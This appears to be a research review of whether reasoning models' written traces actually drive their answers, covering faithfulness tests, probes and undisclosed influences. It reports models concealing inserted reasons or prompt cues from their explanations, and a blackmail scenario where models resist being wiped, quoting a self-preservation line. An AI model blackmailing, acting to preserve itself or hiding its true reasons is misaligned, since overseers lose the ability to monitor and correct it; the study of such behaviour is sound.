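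Hybrids for distilled models did much worse. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11%, but their published results give that figure only if QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model came from the same base as Open-Reasoner-Zero and scored about as well, yet its hybrid recovered only 15% on MATH-500. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitating another model's traces also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

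Other work suggests the same conclusion. A study that Hu and colleagues describe in their survey found that fine-tuning and distillation created many new attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, while GRPO activated far fewer.

However, the hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which runs alongside it at every token to show where the base model's choice differs from its own and which kind of step to take. Reinforcement learning may mainly add better timing, but on hard problems good timing could require much of the skill needed to solve them.

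The title's claim also applies least well to the models that write the most familiar long traces. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, one of the best examples of "learning when", is the model that wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. R1, its distilled versions and QwQ, which write the more familiar traces, all learned partly from written traces. A distilled model also keeps much of its teacher's mix of behaviours, so its checks may partly reflect how the teacher writes.

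### Strengthening surprise

Kim and colleagues changed the behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, one of which activates on words like "Oh!" that mark surprise or realization in conversation. They added this feature's vector to the model's activations at every token as it solved 1,024 Countdown problems, and subtracted it in a separate run.

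| | Surprise weakened | No change | Surprise strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 27.1% | 54.8% |
| Change in average verification count | −2.3 | – | +5.8 |
| Change in average backtracking count | −1.1 | – | +0.9 |

This is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, since the model and the problems stayed the same. Random changes to the activations don't explain the 27.7-point gain well. Strengthening a random conversational feature gave only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one.

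This is much weaker evidence that backtracking caused the gain in accuracy. Weakening surprise reduced backtracking slightly more than strengthening surprise increased it, but accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the feature's direct effect on accuracy (0.228) from its effect through the four behaviours (0.066). On these estimates, the behaviours account for about 22% of the total effect, and the effect through backtracking is not significant. The rest could come from something the labels don't capture, such as trying a wider range of combinations.

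In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown with a reward based 90% on accuracy and 10% on format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The model's traces came to include more questions followed by answers and more statements that disagreed with earlier ones, although the reward did not depend on either. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined as the model needed fewer of them to reach an answer.

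Before reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models on either conversations among several characters or monologues. Both sets covered the same problems and reached correct answers. After 40 training steps, Qwen reached about 38% accuracy with conversations and 28% with monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B the gap widened, with 40% for conversations and 18% for monologues at step 150. This comparison is better controlled than the one with placeholder tokens, because both groups learned from real reasoning.

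For Qwen, the conversational examples mainly made learning faster. The version without any examples eventually caught up, and its text became more conversational as it did. This suggests that such examples give a model an early start on habits it could develop without them, at least if its base is as favourable as Qwen's.

### Training on more rechecks

Rechecks can be useful in training examples even when they rarely correct anything. Kang and colleagues took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and cut them at candidate answers from the first to the sixth. The model that wrote the trace then produced a final answer from that point. This answer differed from the candidate at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

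They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting sets. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces covered fewer problems. The set cut at the sixth candidate covered 3,405 problems, and the set cut at the first covered 6,754. Models trained on the longer traces still scored 4.05 points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3.

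The trained models imitated the rechecking and wrote 5,636 more tokens per trace after their first answer. Nearly all the improvement appeared before the first answer, although that part of the trace stayed about the same length.

Kang and colleagues suggest that rechecks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. This is plausible because a recheck by a second method is in effect another worked solution, but they did not test whether rechecks that used new methods helped more than those that repeated earlier ones.

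The examples in this experiment mostly confirmed right answers, so they could hardly have taught the models to correct wrong ones. Kang and colleagues therefore made five more training sets from about 6,000 problems, varying the share of traces that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. This made no consistent difference to accuracy, which stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% for Llama and between 43.1% and 44.8% for Qwen. In both models, the chance that a wrong candidate answer would be followed by a right one stayed at about 4% to 6%.

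One possible reason is that a trace containing a correction also contains the mistake it corrects. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate both, so learning the mistake could offset any benefit from learning the correction.

Reinforcement learning, which doesn't train the model to copy mistakes, gave a similar result. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution from rechecks by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points and the contribution from rechecks by 0.3. Training these mathematics models to reason at length mostly made them more likely to get the answer right before the visible rechecking began.

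### Training on wrong or irrelevant traces

Some training results suggest that a trace can help a model even if the trace is meaningless. The 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 experiment from the lab of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. Stechly and colleagues replaced the correct training traces for a formal reasoning task with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance did not get worse. Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before giving the right answer.

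Kambhampati's group later argued, in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that researchers should stop calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" traces. Kambhampati himself hypothesizes that a reasoning model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls approximate retrieval. The trace adds text to the model's context that makes a correct continuation more likely, much as muttering related words might jog a person's memory. On this account, the text can be useful without describing how the model produced the answer.

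In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, quoted in Quanta Magazine, complained that researchers who call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" assume what they need to prove. He proposed using a neutral label such as "G0034" to see whether anyone could then show that the code implemented understanding. The same caution is reasonable for "verification", because a sentence can get that label without any real check.

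The best reply to the corrupted-trace experiment is that models may still use a meaningful trace when they have one, even if they *can* reach the answer without it. Suppose one model learns the robe problem from nonsense traces and another from correct ones, and both answer 3. The first must get 3 without a written sum, but the second may still rely on the line "2 + 1 = 3". We can't determine whether it does from their equal accuracy, but we could by editing that line in a finished trace.

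The kind of text also matters. Placeholder tokens did not help Llama learn Countdown, and monologues helped it less than conversations did. But filler is evidently enough in some settings, since researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a written chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine. The wrong solutions in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment are an intermediate case, because their answers were wrong but the procedure they showed was useful.

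The finding about invalid traces is harder to answer because it shows that even a model trained on correct traces can give a right answer that doesn't follow from its written steps. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, also doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. R1-Zero's reward, for example, did not depend on the content of its reasoning.

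It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest models. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures on certain reasoning tasks, especially by smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further and says the company's model reasons as a person would. His main example is the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026.

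The difficulty of such problems gives some reason to expect the text to matter more. A small model may learn a puzzle well enough to solve it with little help from its trace, but a long proof has many intermediate results that later steps need, and writing them down is an obvious way for a model to keep them available. Still, solving the problem doesn't show that the trace accurately describes how the model did it. OpenAI released only a summary of the trace, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can't examine the original.

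The encouraging results from Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiments and Kim and colleagues' training runs call for the same caution, because both used models of about 3 billion parameters, mostly on the puzzle Countdown. A puzzle is too narrow a test to show that backtracking is what makes large models succeed, just as it is too narrow to show that the content of their traces is dispensable.

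## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Many tests of whether the answer causally depends on the written steps build on a set that researchers devised in 2023. This was before the first reasoning models, so the researchers altered short chains of thought.

### Early tests on short chains

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. Its chains averaged four sentences. The team altered them in four ways:

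- *Truncation*: they used forced answering after each sentence of the chain.
- *Inserted mistakes*: they replaced one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there.
- *Paraphrase*: they had a model reword the beginning of the chain, then regenerated the rest.
- *Filler*: they replaced the whole chain with dots.

In one multiple-choice question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four TVs. The task is to find the share of the population with at least four. In its original chain of thought, the model multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so the model was relying on the chain.

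They cut each chain at different points and recorded how often the answer matched the one from the full chain. The truncation score is the area above the curve of match rate against cut point, so it is 0 if cutting the chain never changes the answer. The score for inserted mistakes is calculated the same way.

| Questions | Truncation score | Inserted-mistake score | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
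|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logical reasoning (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How much the model depended on the chain was also a poor predictor of whether the chain helped. On LogiQA the model relied on its chains a good deal but gained only one point of accuracy, and on HellaSwag the chains made its answers worse.

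Paraphrasing the chains made little difference to accuracy, and filler dots did not improve it. The chains' benefit therefore didn't seem to come from their exact wording, or just from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their chains. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on a chain more when it can't do the task without one. If so, a strong model working on easy problems should show little dependence, however much it writes.

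### Scoring each step of a long trace

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed a measure called the True-Thinking Score, which tests one sentence of a trace at a time. A version revised in 2026 covers newer models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the answer that the model gives after its full trace, $y^*$, as the reference. It doesn't have to be correct.
2. Use forced answering just after the sentence $s$, and record the probability that the model assigns to $y^*$.
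3. Shift the numbers in the sentence up or down by 1 to 3, which gives an altered sentence $s'$, and record the probability again.
4. Alter the numbers in all the earlier sentences as well, and repeat the comparison between $s$ and $s'$.

If $C$ is the original earlier text and $C'$ the altered version, the two effects are

$$E_{\text{intact}} = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s'), \qquad E_{\text{altered}} = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s'),$$

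and the score is the average of their sizes:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_{\text{intact}}| + |E_{\text{altered}}|\right).$$

The score ignores the sign of each effect, because a step that pushes the model away from its answer is still one the model uses.

Suppose a trace reaches an answer and then checks it by a second method. With the earlier steps intact, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 after the original check and 0.98 after an altered check, an effect of 0.01. With the numbers in the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.15, an effect of 0.45. The score is the average of the two effects, (0.01 + 0.45)/2 = 0.23. The check makes little difference when the earlier steps are intact, but it can support the answer when they are wrong. A test that left the earlier steps alone would miss this.

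Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which means neither effect can be larger than one percentage point of probability. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were over 30% of those by Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Nemotron3-Super-120B had the highest average score, but nearly 30% of its steps were still decorative. In AIME traces by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

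Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, the model works out the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", computes the same expression to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of that check scored below 0.005. In another, Nemotron3-Nano checks a trigonometric identity it has already derived. Altering the numbers in the check changed the probability of the model's answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

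Nemotron3-Super-120B largely kept its accuracy when it answered without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were removed. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average output fell from 732 tokens to 488. They describe this as a 66% reduction, but by their own counts it is about a third.

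In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues show that a model can have a correct check in its text and not use it. They collected cases in which the earlier steps contained inserted errors, a low-scoring check was correct, and the model followed the errors anyway. While the model processed the check, they added the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps to the model's activations. At the most effective layer, this corrected about 51% of the answers.

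The score measures only how a step affects an answer given immediately afterwards. Early in a trace, the model may be unable to give the final answer with or without the step, so both probabilities are close to zero and so is the score. A sentence that announces a new method could determine the final answer and still look decorative, because its effect comes through calculations the model has yet to write. The pruning experiment has the same limitation, because once the model has written those calculations, the sentence that led to them can be removed without changing the answer.

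### Steps that redirect the trace

To measure the effect of a plan, researchers need to let the model continue after the sentence they change. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. From the start of every sentence in these traces, they had the model write 100 new continuations, each ending in a final answer.

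They kept the continuations in which the replacement sentence $T_i$ differed in meaning from the original sentence $S_i$. The importance of the original is then

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right],$$

where $A$ is the final answer when the original sentence stays in and $A'$ the final answer when a different one takes its place. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and grows as they move apart.

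Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, affected the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. When Bogdan and colleagues used a different test, forced answering, on the same model and traces, the ranking reversed and calculations had the most effect.

In one trace, for example, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so it needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model starts converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430, and from that the correct answer of 19. The chance of a correct final answer had been falling until that sentence and then rose sharply. Forced answering did not detect this change, because the model still couldn't give the right answer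 at that point.

In this trace, the model's self-correction also affected the text that followed. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. The decision to recheck 20 affected the sentence that noted the discrepancy with 19, and that sentence affected the model's later return to the discrepancy. The model eventually wrote that leading zeros don't count.

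Twenty traces from one model are a small sample, and the choice of problems favours large effects. A change of direction can easily decide the answer when a model succeeds about half the time, but replacing almost any sentence would make little difference on a problem it nearly always solves.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, also found that models responded more reliably to backtracking than to ordinary continuations. They inserted a misleading step into traces for multiple-choice questions, worded either as a continuation or as a reconsideration. The step restated the options, either with the labels shifted, so that A became B, or with an error added to the option the model had chosen. They counted a response as faithful if the model explicitly rejected the step and kept its conclusion, or accepted the step and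 changed its conclusion to match.

With shifted labels on graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B responded faithfully to 40% of the continuations and 69% of the reconsiderations. For the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the rates were 46% and 63%. But on easier factual questions, three of the six models were slightly less faithful to reconsiderations than to continuations when the step contained a corrupted option.

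Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook an ordinary step and continue on a path they have already set, whereas a reconsideration prompts them to re-evaluate. That fits the results from *Thought Anchors*, but the two studies measure different things. Xiong and colleagues count a model as faithful if it notices a false reconsideration and keeps its answer, even though the step had no effect on the answer.

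The researchers also replaced the conclusion at the end of a trace, and found that the explanation a model writes afterwards can override the new conclusion. On the science questions, five of the six models gave a different answer in 29% to 51% of cases depending on whether they answered immediately or wrote an explanation first. For example, when a trace about Tunisia ended by choosing B, QwQ answered B if it had to answer immediately, but A after writing a short explanation. So the short chain that follows a long trace isn't always a summary of it. Some of these departures could be improvements, since a model may recover a correct result from earlier in the trace after the researchers planted a wrong conclusion.

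### Inserting a reason

Text inserted into a trace affects the answer most clearly when the question leaves the model free to choose. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had one item that the models almost always listed, such as Albert Einstein for the scientists. The researchers then added a thought to the trace to rule that item out. For Einstein, the plausible version of this thought was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme version was that he was human and the model hated humans.

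After each list, they asked the model why it had left the item out. The table's last two columns show how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
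| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

When the models' explanations left out the inserted reason, they gave unrelated ones, such as covering a range of fields. The trace was therefore a better guide to the answer than the explanation that followed it.

Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low because Hao and colleagues asked the question after all 30,000 lists, including those that still contained the item. After a plausible reason, R1 kept the item in 44% of its lists. If all its disclosures came from the other 56%, where it left the item out, it disclosed the reason in about 63% of those lists. For extreme reasons, the same correction raises R1's rate only to 7%, so it still rarely disclosed them.

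The experiment shows that text in a trace *can* determine an answer. It is weaker evidence that ordinary reasoning steps do, because a sentence like "I must avoid Einstein" acts as an instruction about the output. A list of great scientists also has no correct answer, so the model can't detect the interference by checking its work, as it could detect a wrong number in a sum.

### Why a step can look dispensable

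When several steps support the same result, each can look useless on its own. In the robe trace, R1 states four times that the white fiber is 1 bolt. Deleting one statement leaves three others, so a test that removes one sentence at a time could find no effect for any of the four, even if removing all of them would change the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report an extreme case in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems right when told to answer directly and 96% right when it wrote a chain of thought first. Yet removing one sentence from the chain changed its answer only about 1% of the time. They call this scaffolding and describe the steps as interchangeable. A simpler possibility is that later sentences repeat what earlier ones establish. Once a chain states the result, the model can answer without most of the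 working.

The True-Thinking Score deals with part of this problem by altering the earlier steps too. But it leaves the question unchanged, so a model that can work out the answer from the question alone may ignore any number of altered steps. The MATH problems are easy for many recent models, so a decorative share of 60% on them doesn't mean that the same model would ignore 60% of its steps in a long proof.

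Shifting numbers by up to 3 is a sensible way to test a calculation, but it can't test a step that contains no numbers, such as R1's decision to read "half that much" as half of the blue fiber. Zhao and colleagues delete such sentences instead, so the scores for calculations and verbal steps come from different tests. When they alter the earlier text, they change only its numbers, leaving verbal plans and interpretations unchanged.

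Another difficulty is that edited text is often not what the model would have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how much this matters in a fictional scenario where a model reads company emails and learns that an executive who plans to wipe it is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive. Macar and colleagues added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns to the trace. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Someone who used only handwritten edits would have concluded that the trace hardly mattered.

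This objection is weaker in mathematics, where the True-Thinking Score has mostly been used. When Macar and colleagues repeated the test on MATH problems, the surrounding text showed no reaction to a handwritten insertion in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for sentences the model had produced. They suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

A model can also restate an idea later in the trace after researchers delete it. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, then measured the effect of removing it. Planning statements were harder to remove, but removing them had larger effects. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. These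 statements seem to have been closer to justifications than motives, although Macar and colleagues caution that the result doesn't settle whether self-preservation influences the model in some way that the text doesn't show.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. An average trace in *Thought Anchors* requires about 14,000 continuations, 100 for each of its roughly 144 sentences. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) offers evidence that probes can predict which sentences are important without all this resampling, which would make larger studies practical.

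Self-correction also complicates comparisons between short chains and long traces. If a researcher inserts a mistake and the model notices it, the answer stays the same. Lanham and colleagues would count that as evidence that the model did not need its chain, while Xiong and colleagues count it as faithful. A model that often rechecks its work will recover from more inserted mistakes, so the older test by Lanham and colleagues could make a long trace appear less important even though the model read it more carefully.

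### One test on both kinds of text

Basu and Chakraborty tested ordinary and reasoning models in the same way. They removed one sentence at a time from the written steps and recorded how often the answer changed. They also showed the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it recovered the answer.

| | Film reviews: removal changes answer | Film reviews: one sentence is enough | School mathematics: removal changes answer | School mathematics: one sentence is enough |
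|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning off | 7.2% | 89.7% | 6.5% | 40.1% |
| Grok-4, reasoning on | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps, while long thinking without that training doesn't. The numbers for o4-mini can't support this. The film-review task has only two answers, positive and negative. A model that saw one sentence and guessed at random would match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Many of its outputs were probably missing or in a form the scoring program didn't recognise. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's trace, so the sentences that Basu and Chakraborty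 removed must have come from a visible short chain.

The result for DeepSeek-R1-32B is hard to reconcile with the pruning experiment. If removing one sentence changed the answer 91% of the time, removing half of a trace should greatly reduce accuracy, yet Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy stayed largely intact. The models and problems differ, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap. This version of R1 is also a distilled model, so it is a poor example of what reinforcement learning does by itself.

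Grok-4 comes closest to a matched pair in this comparison because it was tested with reasoning on and off. Removing a sentence changed its answers more often with reasoning on than off in mathematics, but less often on film reviews, so neither mode had a consistent advantage. The test would also favour short chains even if the model relied just as heavily on a long trace, because a long trace usually states its results more than once and removing one sentence can leave the result stated elsewhere.

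## Whether the model has settled on its answer before the text says so

Changing or removing part of the reasoning text can show that an answer depends on it, but not when the model reached the answer. A model might settle on option B in the first few lines and then write several paragraphs that seem to weigh A, C and D. Those paragraphs would not reflect the model's internal state, even if every sentence in them were correct.

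Researchers look for early commitment to an answer by estimating the model's final answer at many points in a trace and comparing each estimate with what the model has written by then.

### Two ways to read an answer early

Forced answering after step $i$ gives one such estimate, the probability

$$c_i = P(A_f \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_i),$$

where $x$ is the question, $r_1$ to $r_i$ are the steps so far and $A_f$ is the answer the model gave after the full trace. If $c_i$ is close to 1 from the start, the model could have given that answer without the text. If it climbs, the text probably helped. Most of this research uses multiple-choice questions, which leave only a few options to follow.

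Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, made five open-weight reasoning models answer at 10% intervals through the trace. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar rise in the probability of the final answer for nearly every model tested.

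Ballon and colleagues also replaced the partial traces with other text of the same length. Compared with no trace, random tokens changed accuracy by −3.9 to +4.2 points, and a trace from a different question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0. The right trace with its tokens shuffled added at most 10.8 points, while the real traces added 18.1 to 33.1. So on these questions, most of the benefit came from the content of the text. But the content sometimes did harm, since 7% to 11% of answers on GPQA Diamond were right with no trace and wrong after the full one.

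Forced answering interrupts the model where it would normally have continued, which can distort the result. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell between the 90% and 100% points of the trace because 27% of its traces contained a formatting command for boxed answers that pushed the forced answer towards option A. The drop is therefore not evidence that the model lost confidence at the last moment.

A probe avoids the interruption because it predicts the final answer from the model's activations as the model writes. But it can only detect information stored in a form it can use.

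### Three kinds of model compared

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, applied forced answering to three instruction-tuned models, two reasoning models and three distilled ones. They mostly used questions, such as commonsense ones, on which earlier work had found that a chain of thought helps little, and added GPQA as a harder set. They compared each model's answer before any reasoning with its answer afterwards.

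The distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, the instruction-tuned models in 25% and the reasoning models in 24%. When they changed an answer, the reasoning models corrected a mistake more often than the instruction-tuned models did. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely heavily on their text, while the text of the other two kinds more often justifies an answer the model already had.

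The 65% is probably inflated. The table shows accuracy before and after the written reasoning for three models of the same size, all derived from Qwen2.5-32B.

| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B (reasoning) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 87% → 86% | 84% → 87% | 19% → 86% |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87% → 82% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 86% |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34% → 36% | 40% → 93% | 37% → 80% |
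| GPQA | 36% → 47% | 40% → 64% | 38% → 61% |

The distilled model's first answers are about as good as the others' except on the commonsense questions, where they fall to 19%, about what guessing among five options would give. A model that gets 86% on reading comprehension from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, should surely do better than chance on questions about everyday life, so the forced-answer prompt probably failed to get a proper answer out of it. The two smaller distilled models scored near chance on almost every set. A first answer picked at random from five options will differ from the final one 80% of the time, whatever the model writes in between.

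The 24% for reasoning models is also an average of widely varying results. On LSAT analytical reasoning, which asks for arrangements that satisfy a list of rules, the written reasoning raised accuracy by 53 points for QwQ-32B and 57 for Qwen3-32B, so at least 57% of Qwen3-32B's answers must have changed. For the instruction-tuned models, a short chain on the same questions changed accuracy by between −1 and +2 points. This is one of the study's clearest differences between short chains and long traces.

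In the step-by-step curves, the instruction-tuned models' confidence in the final answer was mostly flat, except on hard sets such as GPQA. Qwen3-32B's curves were often flat too, while QwQ's moved more, even when the answer stayed the same. In the distilled models, confidence often jumped at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues think this shows that the whole chain was necessary. It could also mean that the model gave a sensible forced answer only once the text had stated one to copy.

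### Steering and disclosure come apart

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted cues in the prompt that pointed to a randomly chosen option. One was a statement that a Stanford professor thought that option was the answer, and the other was a block of metadata with the option in its answer field. They looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, and counted a cue as disclosed only if the model's text acknowledged its use rather than just mentioning it.

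After an adjustment for chance switches, the instruction-tuned models disclosed the cue at most 11% of the time, and the reasoning models disclosed it 33% to 72% of the time. The distilled models disclosed the professor cue 33% to 51% of the time, but the metadata cue only 0% to 41%.

The curves for these cases show that whether the text acknowledges the cue is separate from whether it steers the model to the answer. In the two smaller distilled models, confidence in the suggested answer often rose through the text although the text never mentioned the cue, so the chain apparently steered the model to the answer while leaving out a reason for it. In the reasoning models, confidence in the suggested answer was high from the start and stayed there, even when the text gave the cue as a reason for the answer. That disclosure was accurate, but the model didn't need the text to reach the answer.

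The second of these results is more secure. The published example of steering without disclosure comes from a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on the commonsense questions, where its forced first answers were no better than guesses, so its confidence in *any* answer would have started low and risen. The example of disclosure without steering comes from QwQ on GPQA, and there is no sign that QwQ had trouble answering directly.

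### Probes, forced answers and a reader

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how early a probe, forced answering and a reader could identify the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The reader was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and named the option it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if the text hadn't yet shown a preference. It was told not to solve the question itself. If the probe or the forced answer is right much earlier than the reader, the model could already give an answer that its text has not revealed. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

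They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and GPQA Diamond. To summarize the difference, they plotted each method's accuracy against position in the trace, fitted a smooth curve, and compared the slopes at every 5% of the trace:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}\,\right|,$$

averaged over the whole trace. Here $\Delta$ is the rate at which a method's accuracy rises.

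| | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall questions | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, recall questions | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the recall questions, the probe could predict R1's answer almost immediately, so it had little room to improve while the reader caught up. On the science questions, the probe and the reader improved at nearly the same rate, which Boppana and colleagues take as a sign of genuine reasoning.

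Because the measure compares slopes, it can miss a constant lead. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% over a trace while the reader's rises from 20% to 50%. The measured gap is zero, although the probe is 30 points ahead throughout. R1's gap of 0.012 on hard questions therefore means that the two accuracies rose at nearly the same rate. It doesn't show that a reader could name the answer as early as the probe could. In gpt-oss-120b, the gap on the science questions was still about half as large as on the recall questions, so the contrast between the two sets is much weaker in that model.

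Two of R1's traces illustrate the averages. In one, R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In the other, R1 had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

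### Backtracking and shifts of belief

In the same study, Boppana and colleagues tested whether a "Wait" in the text goes with real uncertainty inside the model. They used Gemini to label three kinds of *inflection point*: backtracking, sudden realizations, and reconsiderations of an earlier step. They then separated R1's responses to the recall questions by the probe's confidence, which stayed at 90% or more throughout 215 of the 522 responses.

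Inflection points made up 2.0% of the steps in these confident responses and 4.5% in the rest. The rates were 0.1% and 0.3% for backtracking alone, and 0.4% and 0.9% for realizations. The pattern was similar in gpt-oss-120b, where inflection points made up 5.3% and 9.6% of the steps.

The paper's abstract describes inflection points as appearing "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief, but "mostly" would be safer. R1's overall rate was 3.8% of steps, which implies that about one in seven of its inflection points came from a response in which the probe was confident throughout. The comparison group contains all other responses, so it can include ones without a large shift, such as any where the probe's confidence stayed at 70%.

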